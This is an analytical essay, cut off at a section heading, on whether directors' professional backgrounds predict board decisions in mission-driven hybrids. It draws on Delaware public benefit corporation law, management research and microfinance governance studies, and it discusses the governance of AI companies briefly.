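# Do directors' professional backgrounds predict how boards handle conflicts between mission and profit?

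## Boards, missions and what it would mean to predict

A board of directors has final authority over an organization. When an organization has a public mission and also needs to earn income, its board sometimes has to choose between the two. Examples include a lender that makes small loans to poor households and must cover its costs, or a hospital that treats patients who cannot pay. Researchers in management, finance and law have asked whether directors' careers predict that choice, such as whether a board of former bankers would lean more towards income than a board of former charity workers. The question now also arises for companies that build advanced AI, because two of the leading ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a public mission written into their charters.

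### What boards decide and who can remove them

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law is the usual reference point. An ordinary company's board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the top executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, an official state summary of the law. Some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, as long as most of them had no conflicting interest in it.

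Stockholders elect the directors, and under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. A charter can reserve seats for one class of stock, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Only stockholders have the right to sue directors. When Anthropic announced its own governance structure, it pointed out that all these mechanisms, along with paying directors in stock, push a board towards the stockholders' financial interests.

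A nonprofit has no stockholders and cannot pay dividends or hand its profits to the people who control it (Carlson and Calder, 2018, *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*). It may earn money and pay reasonable salaries, but it must use its revenue for its charitable purpose. Its directors owe the usual duties of care and loyalty, plus a duty of obedience to the organization's mission and governing documents. In California, for example, a nonprofit may have voting members who elect the directors. If it has none, the members' rights pass to the board (Nonprofit Law Blog, *Starting a Nonprofit*), which then chooses its own successors. If such a board strays from the mission, in most states only the attorney general has standing to intervene.

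The benefit corporation combines parts of both. It is a for-profit company with stockholders who elect the board, and its charter names a public benefit that the directors must weigh alongside profit. Delaware's version is the public benefit corporation, or PBC. (In Maine, the same term means a charity, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Guide for Board Members*.) Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific benefit named in the charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider employees or the public only so far as doing so also helps the stockholders.

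The duty to balance is broad, but few people can enforce it. Only stockholders can sue over it, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a private company worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would need about $2 billion of stock, compared with $2 million if the company were listed. The intended beneficiaries have no claim, because under the statute directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. The company must report to its stockholders on the benefit at least every two years, but it need not show the report to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

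Until July 2026 no Delaware court had ruled on what this duty means when control of a PBC changes hands. *Drakes Landing* settled part of the question. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) sets out the facts. MPower needed cash urgently, and two of its existing lenders offered a rescue on terms that let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, in 2021. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake from about 25% of the stock to about 85%. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal, and other stockholders sued, mainly arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better one.

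In an ordinary company, a sale of control triggers the *Revlon* rule, which requires directors to run a process reasonably designed to get the best price. The court held that this rule cannot apply to directors when the statute requires them to balance price against other things. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that PBC directors "can and must balance". The court then dismissed the suit under a statutory safe harbor, which protects any balancing decision by informed and disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. The plaintiffs had attacked only the search for a better price and had never alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about the mission or the people affected. Cooley stresses that MPower therefore won without having to show that its directors had done any balancing.

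The law specifies what PBC directors must consider but lets them decide how much weight to give each factor. Two PBC boards could therefore receive the same offer, decide in opposite ways, and both win in court. This is the main reason to look at the directors themselves, although it does not follow that their careers explain how they weigh those factors.

### Hybrids, drift and real conflicts

A hybrid organization pursues a social mission and commercial income together. The term describes what an organization does, whatever its legal form, so a nonprofit hospital and a PBC can both be hybrids. *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018) draws on ten years of interviews with founders and employees of hundreds of social enterprises, nonprofits and companies. The vast majority said their social and financial goals did not always align.

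The result people fear is usually called mission drift, a term scholars use loosely. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, call the concept "poorly defined" and propose that drift is a gap outsiders perceive between what an organization does and what they take it to be. They argue that drift can help when the old course no longer suits the organization's surroundings. That is a reasonable theory of reputation, but a forecast needs an outcome that can be measured. Here, mission drift means a lasting shift of effort from the stated mission towards income or growth. A microfinance institution (a lender that offers small loans and other financial services to poor people) drifts in this sense if its loans get larger year after year because it has moved to richer clients. This definition excludes a single bad year and leaves open whether the shift was a mistake, since the larger loans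 may have kept the lender in business.

Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, faced a true conflict, in which the mission costs money. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the boycotts, divestments and lawsuits that followed, and a loss of billions in Unilever's market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling permanently. A researcher who scores board votes would record this case as a decision for the mission as the directors understood it, while one who scores outcomes would record the opposite. Studies of boards differ in which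 they measure, but most measure outcomes because votes are private.

Mission and profit often don't conflict. Anthropic says that in most of its daily decisions, public benefit and commercial success support each other, because its safety research depends on building the most advanced models and sales help pay for them. This claim suits the company, but something like it must be true of any hybrid that survives on what it sells. When a decision serves both mission and income, a banker and a charity worker have the same reason to vote yes, so their votes don't show whether their backgrounds matter. Anthropic's own example of a real conflict is the temptation to be first to market with a new model before checking it carefully for catastrophic risks. Researchers can test the effect of directors' backgrounds only on decisions like this, which are rare.

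### What counts as a professional background

A director's professional background is the field in which that person spent most of their career. Julie Battilana, Anne-Claire Pache and Chloe Lemmel-Hay use a similar definition in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They class directors as social if they worked mainly in nonprofits or public service, and as commercial if they worked mainly in companies or have business training. Including business training broadens the definition, since a business degree is not a career. Other traits are more closely correlated with background, and studies can easily attribute the effect of one to another.

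Gender is the most common of these. Battilana describes two studies she co-wrote on founders of social ventures. In one, founders who had worked in both business and the social sector were more likely than others to set up a hybrid. In the other, women were less likely than men to do so. If the women in a sample have also spent more of their careers in charities, a study that records only gender or only career will pick up part of the effect of the other.

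Values are harder to separate from professional background, because a résumé doesn't list them. A person may spend thirty years in banking and care mainly about poor borrowers. Battilana, Pache and Lemmel-Hay classify directors by where they worked, but then report that boards split into social and commercial camps when members "don't share the same values". Perhaps careers produce values, or people with certain values seek out certain careers, but in either case a director's values are distinct from their career.

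A director's independence depends on current financial and personal ties. Maine allows no more than 49% of a charity's directors to be "financially interested", which covers anyone the charity has paid for services in the past twelve months and their close relatives. A retired investment banker with no stake in a hospital is independent of it, while a doctor on its payroll is not, regardless of their earlier careers.

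Directors also differ in whom they represent. Two of MPower's directors held their seats because a lender had designated them, and they recused themselves from the vote on the rescue. Anthropic created one board seat for its later investors to fill. Investors could fill such a seat with a former nurse, who would still answer to them. In practice they tend to choose people from finance, so investors often hold many of the seats on a board with many financiers. A study that finds such boards more commercial has to show whether the directors' backgrounds or the investors' control of seats explains the result.

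### Correlation, forecast and cause

The word "predict" in the question covers three claims, and they need different proof.

In the weakest sense, directors' backgrounds predict outcomes if board composition, the mix of directors by background, correlates with those outcomes. For instance, microfinance lenders with more bankers on the board might make larger loans on average. Records of enough lenders at a single date can establish this correlation, but not whether the bankers or the larger loans came first.

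Prediction requires more than a correlation. Suppose an analyst wants to know how a lender will treat its poorest clients in two years, and already knows its size, finances and past conduct. Board composition predicts the outcome if adding data on today's board makes the forecast more accurate. The board data must predate the outcome, and the analyst should test the model on organizations not used to build it. Many correlations fail this test because a lender that has been drifting from its mission for years will probably continue to do so, and data on its board may add nothing to a forecast based on its past loan sizes.

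A causal claim means that replacing some of the directors, and changing nothing else, would change the outcome. To show this, a researcher needs boards that changed for reasons unrelated to the organization's direction, such as a law that forced them to take new members. Ordinary data seldom include such cases, because whoever picks the directors may have already decided the organization's course. At MPower, for example, the rescue gave the lenders the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board. If all seven were financiers, someone looking at the company a year later might conclude that they had brought it under the lenders' control, even though the deal that gave the lenders control came before the directors were appointed.

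Even careful authors slide from correlation to causation. Battilana first reports that the study of founders' careers "showed a link" between experience in both business and charity and founding a hybrid. A few paragraphs later, she concludes that such experience "can influence" that choice. The careers came before the ventures, so the ventures can't have caused them, but people who already wanted to mix business and charity may have taken jobs in both. Founders whose parents' work had exposed them to both sectors were also more likely to start hybrids, which helps her case because nobody chooses their parents' jobs. However, parents pass on much besides familiarity with the two sectors, and that could also explain the result.

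Someone designing a board, or writing a law about boards, needs to know whether directors' backgrounds affect decisions, because if they don't, choosing directors by background won't change what boards do. An outsider who only wants warning of a change needs only a reliable predictor. If organizations that are about to turn commercial tend to appoint financiers first, those appointments are a useful sign even if the financiers never influence a vote.

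Most people who watch AI companies do so from the outside. Time wrote that questions about who governs these companies "seemed obscure" before November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and then took him back within days. They no longer seem obscure, partly because the companies' promises have been a poor guide to their conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems came near agreed danger thresholds. At several companies, the index found stated commitments to be "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It already grades each company's structure and mandate.

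Directors' careers have an obvious appeal beside such pledges because they are public and easy to collect, and a company cannot revise them after the fact. The standard worry about people appointed to guard a mission is that they will give way to profit, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also go too far in protecting the mission, and harm both it and the investors. Directors' careers might therefore be useful to investors as well as safety advocates, since someone considering investing in an AI company would want to know which way its directors are likely to lean.

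## Why a career might shape a director's vote, and why it might not

### Experience as a filter

The usual starting point is upper echelons theory, which is about executives. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, argued that an organization's strategy and performance are "partially predicted by managerial background characteristics". Their theory starts from the fact that a large organization produces more information than anyone can take in. Bekos and Chari (2026), in *Upper Echelons Theory*, describe how executives filter this information in three steps. Executives look at only part of what is going on, notice only some of what they look at, and interpret what they notice using what they already know and value. They then base their decisions on that interpretation.

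Suppose late payments are rising at a rural branch of a microfinance lender, and two honest, careful directors receive the same board papers. One, who spent thirty years in banking, may turn to the accounts, notice the losses and conclude that the branch should close. The other, who comes from an aid agency, may ask about the clients, learn that the harvest failed and conclude that they need more time to repay.

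Few executives will take psychological tests, so researchers use traits they can look up, such as age, education and career. This makes the theory easy to test, but a career is only a rough guide to what someone notices. Critics cited by Bekos and Chari object that such studies never observe the thinking that supposedly connects a person's background to a decision. As with values, a career may shape how people think or attract people who already think that way, as Jensen and Zajac (2004) acknowledge in *Corporate Elites and Corporate Strategy*.

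In the classic test, from 1958, DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave 23 middle managers a long description of a steel company and asked which problem a new president should deal with first. Five of the six sales managers (83%) put sales first, compared with 29% of the other managers. A group of six is too small to give a reliable estimate of the effect.

In 1988 James Walsh looked for the same pattern and found no simple link between managers' fields and the problems they saw. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, replicated both studies and concluded that the results differed because the procedures did. Managers saw a wider range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to name more. Most of the links the researchers found between experience and perception were negative, so experience may affect what managers overlook more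 than what they notice. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, studied top executives at work and found that their fields affected which changes they perceived in their organization's effectiveness, but not which changes they perceived outside the organization.

I expect the filter to matter most when a board is in a hurry. Directors on an emergency call are in a position more like that of Dearborn and Simon's managers, who had to name a single problem. If the board instead spends a day on the decision and works from a written list of considerations, it more closely resembles the managers whom Beyer and colleagues encouraged to think of more problems. In research on executives, Bekos and Chari similarly report that people under heavy pressure at work rely more on past experience.

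The evidence that careers shape what people notice is weak overall, yet Jensen and Zajac point out that executives' careers predict some company decisions quite well, especially acquisitions. Careers may therefore influence decisions in some other way.

### Logics, networks and reputations

A career might shape a director's vote through what sociologists call an institutional logic, the set of goals and habits of judgment that a person learns in a field. Bankers learn a financial logic, in which a good loan earns a return that matches its risk. People who work in local service learn a community logic, in which a loan that keeps the village shop open can be a success even if the lender loses a little on it. Jensen and Zajac describe a similar pattern in ordinary companies. People with careers in finance tend to see a firm as a collection of assets that generate returns, and so as something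 to buy and sell in pieces. Chief executives who came up through production tend to prefer growing from within.

Filters and logics differ in what would change a director's vote. If a filter kept the banker on the lender's board from noticing the failed harvest, telling them about it might change their vote. If they know about the harvest and still think a lender shouldn't carry loans that lose money, they are following a logic, and more information won't change their vote. Researchers have tested the contrast between financial and community logics on the boards of community banks.

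Directors can also absorb a logic from the organization they join. Alexander, Weiner and Bogue compared national surveys of hospital boards from 1989 and 1997 and concluded that boards were changing selectively, to cope with a competitive market while keeping their traditional ties to communities. A retired executive on such a board regularly hears both market and community arguments, so after ten years it is hard to tell from a label like "business background" which logic they follow.

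Networks and reputations give directors a more self-interested reason to vote a particular way. Many directors sit on several boards and carry practices from one to another, and many would like further seats. Zajac and Westphal (1996), in *Director Reputation, CEO-Board Power, and the Dynamics of Board Interlocks*, used seven years of data on 491 of the largest American corporations to follow chief executives who served as outside directors elsewhere. Some had sat on boards that split the jobs of chief executive and chair, which usually strengthens a board against management. For each split, Zajac and Westphal's model implies about 44% more new appointments to boards that controlled management tightly and about 34% fewer to passive boards. Directors who had sat on boards that combined the two jobs saw the opposite.

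If hybrids recruit in the same way, a former banker who hopes to join more bank boards has a reason to look prudent with money, and a charity director who hopes to lead a foundation has a reason to defend the mission. But directors' reputations in this study came from what their boards did while they served, and the study did not sort directors by field. A director's record on earlier boards may therefore be a better guide than their profession.

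### Role, duty, information and power

The same professional background can have opposite effects depending on a director's role. Jensen and Zajac studied 200 Fortune 500 companies from 1985 to 1995. They counted a person as having a finance background if that person had spent at least five more years in finance, accounting or law than in other functions. The odds that a company was highly diversified across unrelated industries were about 3.7 times as high if its chief executive had a finance background. Each additional person with a finance background elsewhere on the board roughly halved those odds.

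One explanation is that chief executives have their jobs and much of their wealth tied up in one company, so diversifying protects them, and a larger company brings them more pay and prestige. Outside directors get little of this and are supposed to protect shareholders, who can diversify on their own by buying other stocks. The explanation fits other executives on the board less well, because their jobs were also at stake, yet those with finance backgrounds behaved more like the outside directors. Still, a study that counts all the financiers on a board, including the chief executive, could average two opposite effects and find no effect.

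Legal duty can also override training, but only when the law gives a clear answer, as the *Revlon* rule does for the sale of an ordinary company. PBC directors have freedom in how they balance mission and profit, which leaves more room for habits learned in a career. Research on executives supports the general point. Bekos and Chari report that top managers' traits influenced strategy more in the computer industry, where managers have wide discretion, than in natural gas, where they have little.

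Management controls much of what outside directors know. Jensen and Zajac cite an older argument that outside directors learn about the company and its chief executive mainly from the other executives on the board, who report to the chief executive. Suppose managers at the microfinance lender want to raise the minimum loan, and they tell the board in its briefing paper that the only alternative is to close four branches. Directors from charities may well vote for the larger loans, and someone who saw only the vote would conclude that their backgrounds made no difference.

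Finally, directors may have strong views but no power to act on them. Golden and Zajac (2001), in *When will boards influence strategy?*, described strategic change as inclination times power, which implies that a board with no power has no effect, however strongly its members feel. Using surveys and records from more than 3,000 hospitals, they found that a board's make-up and working habits affected strategic change most when the board was powerful. They measured how much hospitals changed, so their results can't show whether business-minded boards moved hospitals away from their missions.

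### Seven directors and one vote

To see how much these objections matter, suppose a board of seven votes by majority on a proposal that would earn more money but somewhat harm the mission. Each director with a commercial career backs it with probability 0.7, and each director with a mission career backs it with probability 0.4. They vote independently.

With five commercial and two mission directors, the proposal can get its four votes in three ways:

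- At least four commercial directors back it, with probability 0.528.
- Exactly three commercial directors back it and at least one mission director joins them, with probability 0.309 × 0.64 = 0.198.
- Exactly two commercial directors back it and both mission directors join them, with probability 0.132 × 0.16 = 0.021.

The total is 0.747, or about a 75% chance of approval. With two commercial and five mission directors, the chance is about 47%. Each replacement of a commercial director with a mission director lowers it by nine or ten points. Majority voting can also magnify individual leanings. Seven commercial directors would approve the proposal 87% of the time and seven mission directors 29%, a gap of 58 points, although their individual chances of voting for it differ by 30 points.

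Real directors talk, defer to each other and sometimes split into camps along what researchers call a faultline. They may also follow the chair, who was the chief executive in 83% of cases in Jensen and Zajac's data. The table shows the chance of approval under different assumptions about who decides.

| Who decides | 5 commercial, 2 mission | 2 commercial, 5 mission | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
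| Directors, voting independently | 75% | 47% | 28 |
| A commercial chair half the time, otherwise independent votes | 72% | 58% | 14 |
| A commercial chair every time | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| A chair picked at random from the seven | 61% | 49% | 13 |
| A chair from the larger group | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| The chief executive, before the meeting | Same on both boards | Same on both boards | 0 |

When directors defer to the chair, the gap between the boards shrinks if both have the same kind of chair. If each board picks its chair from the larger group, the gap is slightly bigger than it would be if directors voted independently. An analyst should therefore record the chair's background separately.

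The last row assumes that the chief executive ignores the board. A more careful chief executive might ask the directors for their views first and drop any proposal that would fail. Both boards would then approve everything put to them, but the mission-heavy board would see fewer commercial proposals. Its make-up would matter a great deal, but the effect would not appear in the voting record.

Weak boards also make the effect hard to detect. Suppose the directors' votes decide only a quarter of conflicts and the chief executive decides the rest, choosing the profitable option 60% of the time with either board. The gap then falls from 28 points to 7. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a researcher would need about 45 decisions from each kind of board to detect the larger gap and about 760 for the smaller one. Few hybrids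 face close to that many real conflicts, so a study of a few dozen decisions that finds no effect is weak evidence that careers don't matter.

### How selection produces the same correlation

Whoever chooses the directors may already favor a course. Westphal and Zajac (1995), in *Who Shall Govern?*, studied 413 large American companies from 1986 to 1991. New directors tended to resemble the chief executive when the chief executive was more powerful than the board, and the existing directors when the board was more powerful. Shivdasani and Yermack, in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, found that companies appointed fewer independent directors when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or when no such committee existed.

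This kind of selection can produce the correlation in the voting example even if careers have no influence. In a hypothetical group of 200 organizations, the founders or owners of 100 have already decided to pursue growth, and those of the other 100 have decided to protect the mission. Whoever is on the board, the first group takes the profitable option in 80% of conflicts and the second takes the profitable option in 40%. Growth-minded owners prefer to appoint commercial people, so 85 of their organizations have commercial-majority boards and 15 have mission-majority boards. Among the mission-minded owners' organizations, 15 have commercial-majority boards and 85 have mission-majority boards.

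A researcher who sees only the boards and one decision from each organization would expect these results:

- Of the 100 commercial-majority boards, 68 + 6 = 74 take the profitable option.
- Of the 100 mission-majority boards, 12 + 34 = 46 take it.

The gap is 28 points, the same as when directors voted independently and their careers affected their votes. Replacing every director in this example would change nothing, but the board's make-up would still give an outsider some evidence of what its owners wanted.

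Westphal and Fredrickson (2001), in *Who directs strategic change?*, found that the past experience of new chief executives seemed to predict changes in corporate strategy, but the effect disappeared once they accounted for the board's experience. Directors had apparently wanted strategies like those of their own home companies and hired chief executives who knew how to carry them out. This supports the idea that directors' experience matters, but directors are also selected, so the apparent effect of their experience may likewise reflect the preferences of whoever chose them.

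Selection and influence can also operate together. *Managerial Style* presents an economic model in which boards choose from a large pool of managers, who have limited attention and must decide what to learn about. The model predicts that in complex settings a manager's personal style will affect the strategy, even though the board has no preferred strategy when it chooses. In simpler settings, the effect is weaker and boards prefer generalists. The argument may apply more strongly to directors, who have even less time to learn about the organization.

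### Observations that separate the explanations

In the example of the 200 organizations, the gap disappears if the researcher compares only organizations that were already pursuing growth. The most obvious check is therefore to measure an organization's course before the directors arrive and see whether it changes afterwards. *Thinking Broad and Deep* comes close to this design, following companies that went public in the United States in 1997, 2001 and 2004 and looking at new outside directors in their first year, with controls for selection. Directors whose earlier experience was both deep and broad had the most influence on strategic change. Controls for selection can only remove reasons for an appointment that the researchers were able to measure, so a seat that changes hands because of a death or a new law provides better evidence.

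Another way to test whether directors' careers influence decisions is to compare organizations with powerful boards to those with powerful chief executives. If careers do influence decisions, their link to outcomes should be strongest where boards are powerful, as Golden and Zajac found for board make-up in hospitals. A stronger link under powerful chief executives would instead suggest that they pick directors to suit a course they have already chosen. The test works less well for boards that choose their own successors, because a powerful board may keep both its course and its type of member for decades.

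A researcher could separate the effects of role and training by following the same people across different positions. A former banker who favors growth as a chief executive but resists it as an outside director elsewhere is responding to the role. If the banker favors growth in both positions, training or personal values are the more likely explanation.

Changing what directors know would help separate the remaining explanations. If management's control of information is hiding differences between directors, giving the board its own staff or outside advisers should make former bankers and former charity workers disagree more. If the differences come from what each group overlooks, showing both groups a full list of a decision's consequences should make them disagree less. And if the groups have learned different ideas of what the organization is for, they could agree on every fact in that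 list and still vote differently.

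## Statistics on microfinance boards

Microfinance seems like a good place to test whether directors' careers matter, because thousands of lenders do similar work and many publish figures on both their clients and their finances. Since 2005 researchers have compared those figures with who sits on the boards, but almost all of them recorded directors' gender, nationality, or role as a donor or founder rather than what the directors had done for a living.

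### Measuring outreach and income

Outreach has two parts, breadth (the number of clients) and depth (how poor they are). Researchers rarely have data on clients' incomes, so they usually estimate depth from average loan size, since poor people tend to borrow small sums. Another measure is the share of borrowers who are women, because women make up the largest part of the very poor, according to *The Effect of Boards on the Performance of Microfinance Institutions* (Mori and Olomi, 2012). To compare countries, some researchers divide the average loan by national income per person. A $400 loan equals 40% of a year's income where income per person is $1,000, and 4% where it is $10,000.

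Return on assets is a lender's operating income divided by its assets. Operational self-sufficiency is its operating revenue divided by the sum of its financing costs, loan losses and running costs, so a lender above 100% covers its costs. *Performance and governance in microfinance institutions* (Mersland and Strøm, 2008) reports these figures for 278 lenders in 60 countries. Self-sufficiency averaged 112% and return on assets 1.5% after inflation. The median lender's average loan was $441.

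The lenders in that sample earned interest of about 39% a year on their loans and spent about 31% on running costs. Those costs tempt lenders to drift from their mission toward larger loans, because a small loan takes almost as much work as a large one. If a loan costs $30 a year to administer, that is 15% of a $200 loan but less than 4% of an $800 loan.

### Why a larger average loan may not mean drift

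Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor clients who each owe $200. Some years later its average loan is $320. The table shows three ways the average could have risen.

| What happened | Average loan | Clients | Original clients still served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lender dropped 400 poor clients and replaced them with richer ones who borrow $500 each | $320 | 1,000 | 600 |
| The lender kept every client, and 400 of them prospered and now borrow $500 each | $320 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
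| The lender kept every client at $200 and added 250 richer ones who borrow $800 each | $320 | 1,250 | 1,000 |

Only the first lender has drifted from its mission. The economists Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz distinguish mission drift from progressive lending, the second case, and cross-subsidization, the third. In cross-subsidization, profits on the large loans may sustain the small ones.

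The number of clients identifies the third lender but doesn't separate the first from the second. To tell those two apart, a researcher needs to know how much new clients borrow. If they still start at $200, the lender is probably still reaching poor people. The share of women borrowers helps only if the richer newcomers are mostly men. Inflation can also make loan sizes misleading. At 10% a year, a $322 loan buys only what a $200 loan bought five years earlier.

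Hossain, Galbreath and colleagues (2024) note in *All in the Family?* that a few very large loans can raise the average loan size at a lender that makes many small ones. Client totals can count the same person more than once, because someone who borrows from several lenders is counted as a client of each. So even a strong link between bankers on the board and larger average loans would not show whether those lenders had stopped serving anyone.

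### The study that came closest to measuring profession

In *Governance and Performance of Microfinance Institutions in Central and Eastern Europe*, Hartarska (2005) combined three surveys of lenders in former communist countries, with data from 1998 to 2002. Of the 140 organizations in the 2001 survey, only 71 had a board, and 34 of those answered her detailed questions about governance. She left out credit unions and cooperatives. For each remaining board, she recorded the share of directors with "financial skills" and the shares who were local businesspeople, women, clients or donor representatives.

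She then estimated how these shares related to outreach and finances, controlling for the lender's size, age and legal type and for economic conditions. The average board had six members, so one seat is a share of about 0.17. The table uses her coefficients to show the differences associated with giving one seat to each type of director instead of, say, a government representative or community leader. Loan size is the average loan as a percentage of national income per person, and "n.s." marks results that were not significant at the 10% level.

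| One seat goes to | Self-sufficiency (points) | Number of borrowers | Loan size (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A director with financial skills | +18 | +7% (n.s.) | +23 (n.s.) |
| A local businessperson | +3 (n.s.) | +42% | +16 (n.s.) |
| A donor's representative | −20 | −30% | −37 |
| A client | +27 | −16% (n.s.) | +80 |
| A woman | −3 (n.s.) | +49% | −58 |

Hartarska concluded that directors with financial skills improve a lender's finances "without affecting outreach". Her results give some support to the claim about finances, since lenders with such a director also had a return on assets about four points higher. The claim about outreach is too strong. Her estimate links these directors to larger loans, which suggests richer clients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +53 points. An effect at the top of that range would be almost as large as the one she found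 for women, in the opposite direction, though modest compared with the average loan size in her sample, 425% of income per person.

The sample is very small for this much analysis. Each of these regressions had 16 explanatory variables and only 35 to 41 lenders, although most lenders appeared in more than one year. However, 13 of her 28 coefficients for board size and make-up were significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about three. Board make-up was probably related to how these lenders performed, but the individual estimates are too uncertain to rely on.

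Financial skills also aren't the same as a financial career, since an aid agency's accountant has them too. "Local businessman" is closer to an occupation, and having such directors was associated with many more borrowers and no significant change in loan size. This fits poorly with the expectation that commercial people narrow a lender's outreach. Chakrabarty and Bass have studied boards' socio-economic expertise, and Pascal, Mersland and Mori have studied chief executives' business education, but neither measure records where a person worked.

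Putting a client on the board has the largest effect on loan size in the table, and the increase suggests richer borrowers. Clients held only 4% of the seats in Hartarska's data, so the effect could reflect a handful of lenders. If the effect is real, one explanation is that existing clients want larger loans for themselves, while people the lender has not yet reached have no seat on the board.

### Two readings of the same rating reports

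Later researchers got larger samples from specialist agencies that rate microfinance lenders. Mersland and Strøm used reports from five of these agencies, with accounts from 1998 to 2007. They recorded directors' nationality but not their professions. Each additional international director was associated with higher running costs and with self-sufficiency that was 9.5 points lower. They suggest that international directors may bring "a culture of higher costs". They define the international director variable as a share of the board, but its values run up to six, so it is probably a count.

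International directors, board size and having an internal auditor who reports to the board had no significant link to loan size or the number of clients. The only board feature with a significant link was having the chief executive as chair, which was associated with about 14,000 more clients. Mersland and Strøm attribute this mainly to the size of the lenders. They also found that no group of directors representing donors, creditors, customers or employees improved finances or outreach.

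Mori and Mersland (2011), in *Boards in microfinance institutions*, used reports by the same five agencies on 379 lenders in 73 countries from 2001 to 2008, but reached a very different conclusion. Lenders with donors on their boards tended to have better finances, more clients and smaller loans. Those with creditors on their boards also tended to have smaller loans. Those with customers on their boards tended to have better finances but larger loans, as in Hartarska's study. These categories record whom a director represents, not their profession.

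The difference probably comes from how Mori and Mersland dealt with reverse causation. Donors may join the boards of lenders that already make small loans to the poor, rather than causing lenders to make them. To address this, Mori and Mersland first predicted who would be on each board from whether an international organization had started the lender, whether the lender was a separate legal entity, and whether it was an NGO, a cooperative or a bank. They then compared the predicted boards with the outcomes. This method works only if those three characteristics affect lending through the board and in no other way.

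That is hard to believe, since an NGO and a bank differ in much more than their directors. Hartarska found that NGOs made far smaller loans than banks even when their boards had the same make-up. The size of the results also makes me doubt them. Taken literally, Mori and Mersland's coefficients mean that adding a donor to a board would multiply the number of customers by 38 and cut the average loan by 99%, from the sample's mean of $751 to about $8. In the unadjusted data, lenders with any of the four groups on the board made larger loans than those with none ($1,003 compared with $752), and the pattern was similar for each group. I would not use the donor result as evidence that directors change anything.

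They explain the financial result by saying that donors like to fund and advise lenders with a credible financial record. If so, the record attracts the donors, which also reverses the direction of cause that the method was supposed to establish.

### Boards observed once

A rating report may cover four or five years of accounts, but it often describes the board only once. Both pairs of researchers therefore assumed that the board had stayed the same throughout, and no statistical adjustment can fix the resulting timing problem. Suppose an agency visits a lender in 2006, finds three bankers on the board and collects accounts going back to 2003. If two of the bankers joined in 2005, the researcher would be using them to explain loans made two years before they arrived.

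Boards change slowly, so the assumption that a lender's board stays the same may be right for most lenders in most years. But each lender contributes only one observation of its board, however many years of accounts it supplies, so researchers cannot compare its loans before and after a banker joined, or check whether knowing who is on the board improves a forecast.

Lenders also choose to be rated, usually to attract funding. Mersland and Strøm point out that their sample has few large regulated banks, which get ratings from firms like Standard & Poor's, and no development programs that offer small loans purely as a social service. It also excludes most small savings cooperatives. The median lender in the sample had 4,900 clients, compared with 10,000 in the industry's main public database, though the median loan size was about the same.

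The sample therefore leaves out many of the most commercial and the most charitable lenders. If boards at these two extremes differ most, a study of the middle will underestimate how closely board make-up is related to outreach. That might partly explain why Mersland and Strøm found so little relationship between the two.

### What predicts larger loans without looking at the board

How often microfinance lenders drift from their mission depends partly on what happens when they become more commercial. *Female directors and social responsibility of microfinance institutions* (Bouslah, Li and Mobarek, 2025) summarizes work by Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch showing that for-profit lenders tend to make larger loans, serve fewer women and earn more than nonprofit lenders. Yet Mersland and Strøm found no significant difference in outreach between shareholder-owned lenders and others.

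The two findings may be compatible. Mersland and Strøm controlled for lenders' size and lending method, and found that those lending to individuals made larger loans than those lending to groups. If shareholders push a lender to grow and to lend to individuals, these controls remove much of the shareholders' effect from the estimate. Similarly, a study of directors that controls for lending method could miss the influence of a banker who persuades the board to drop group lending.

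Bouslah and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Mersland, Nyarko and Szafarz, who found that lenders' outreach matched their mission statements and concluded that mission drift is not a serious concern. This is reassuring about the industry as a whole, but a lender's outreach could also match its mission statement because it moved to richer clients and then rewrote the statement. Comparing statements with outreach also doesn't give forecasters the rate they need, such as how many lenders in a hundred move to richer clients within five years.

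Growth is a better-documented warning sign. In Mori and Mersland's data, a lender with twice the assets of another made loans about 12% to 15% larger, while a lender's age made no significant difference. If individual lenders follow the same pattern as they grow, the average loan of one that becomes ten times as large would rise by roughly half. Anyone can make that forecast from a lender's accounts, so data on directors would be useful only if they improved on it.

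Regulation may also help explain why lenders with bankers on their boards make larger loans. The same results imply that regulated lenders made loans about a third to a half larger than unregulated ones. Mori and Mersland also suggest that regulators often reject directors who lack technical banking knowledge. A lender applying for a banking license might therefore appoint bankers and move to larger loans because of the license. This would be selection without influence, but the bankers' appointment would still be a useful early sign of larger loans if it came first.

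### Conflicting results from East Africa

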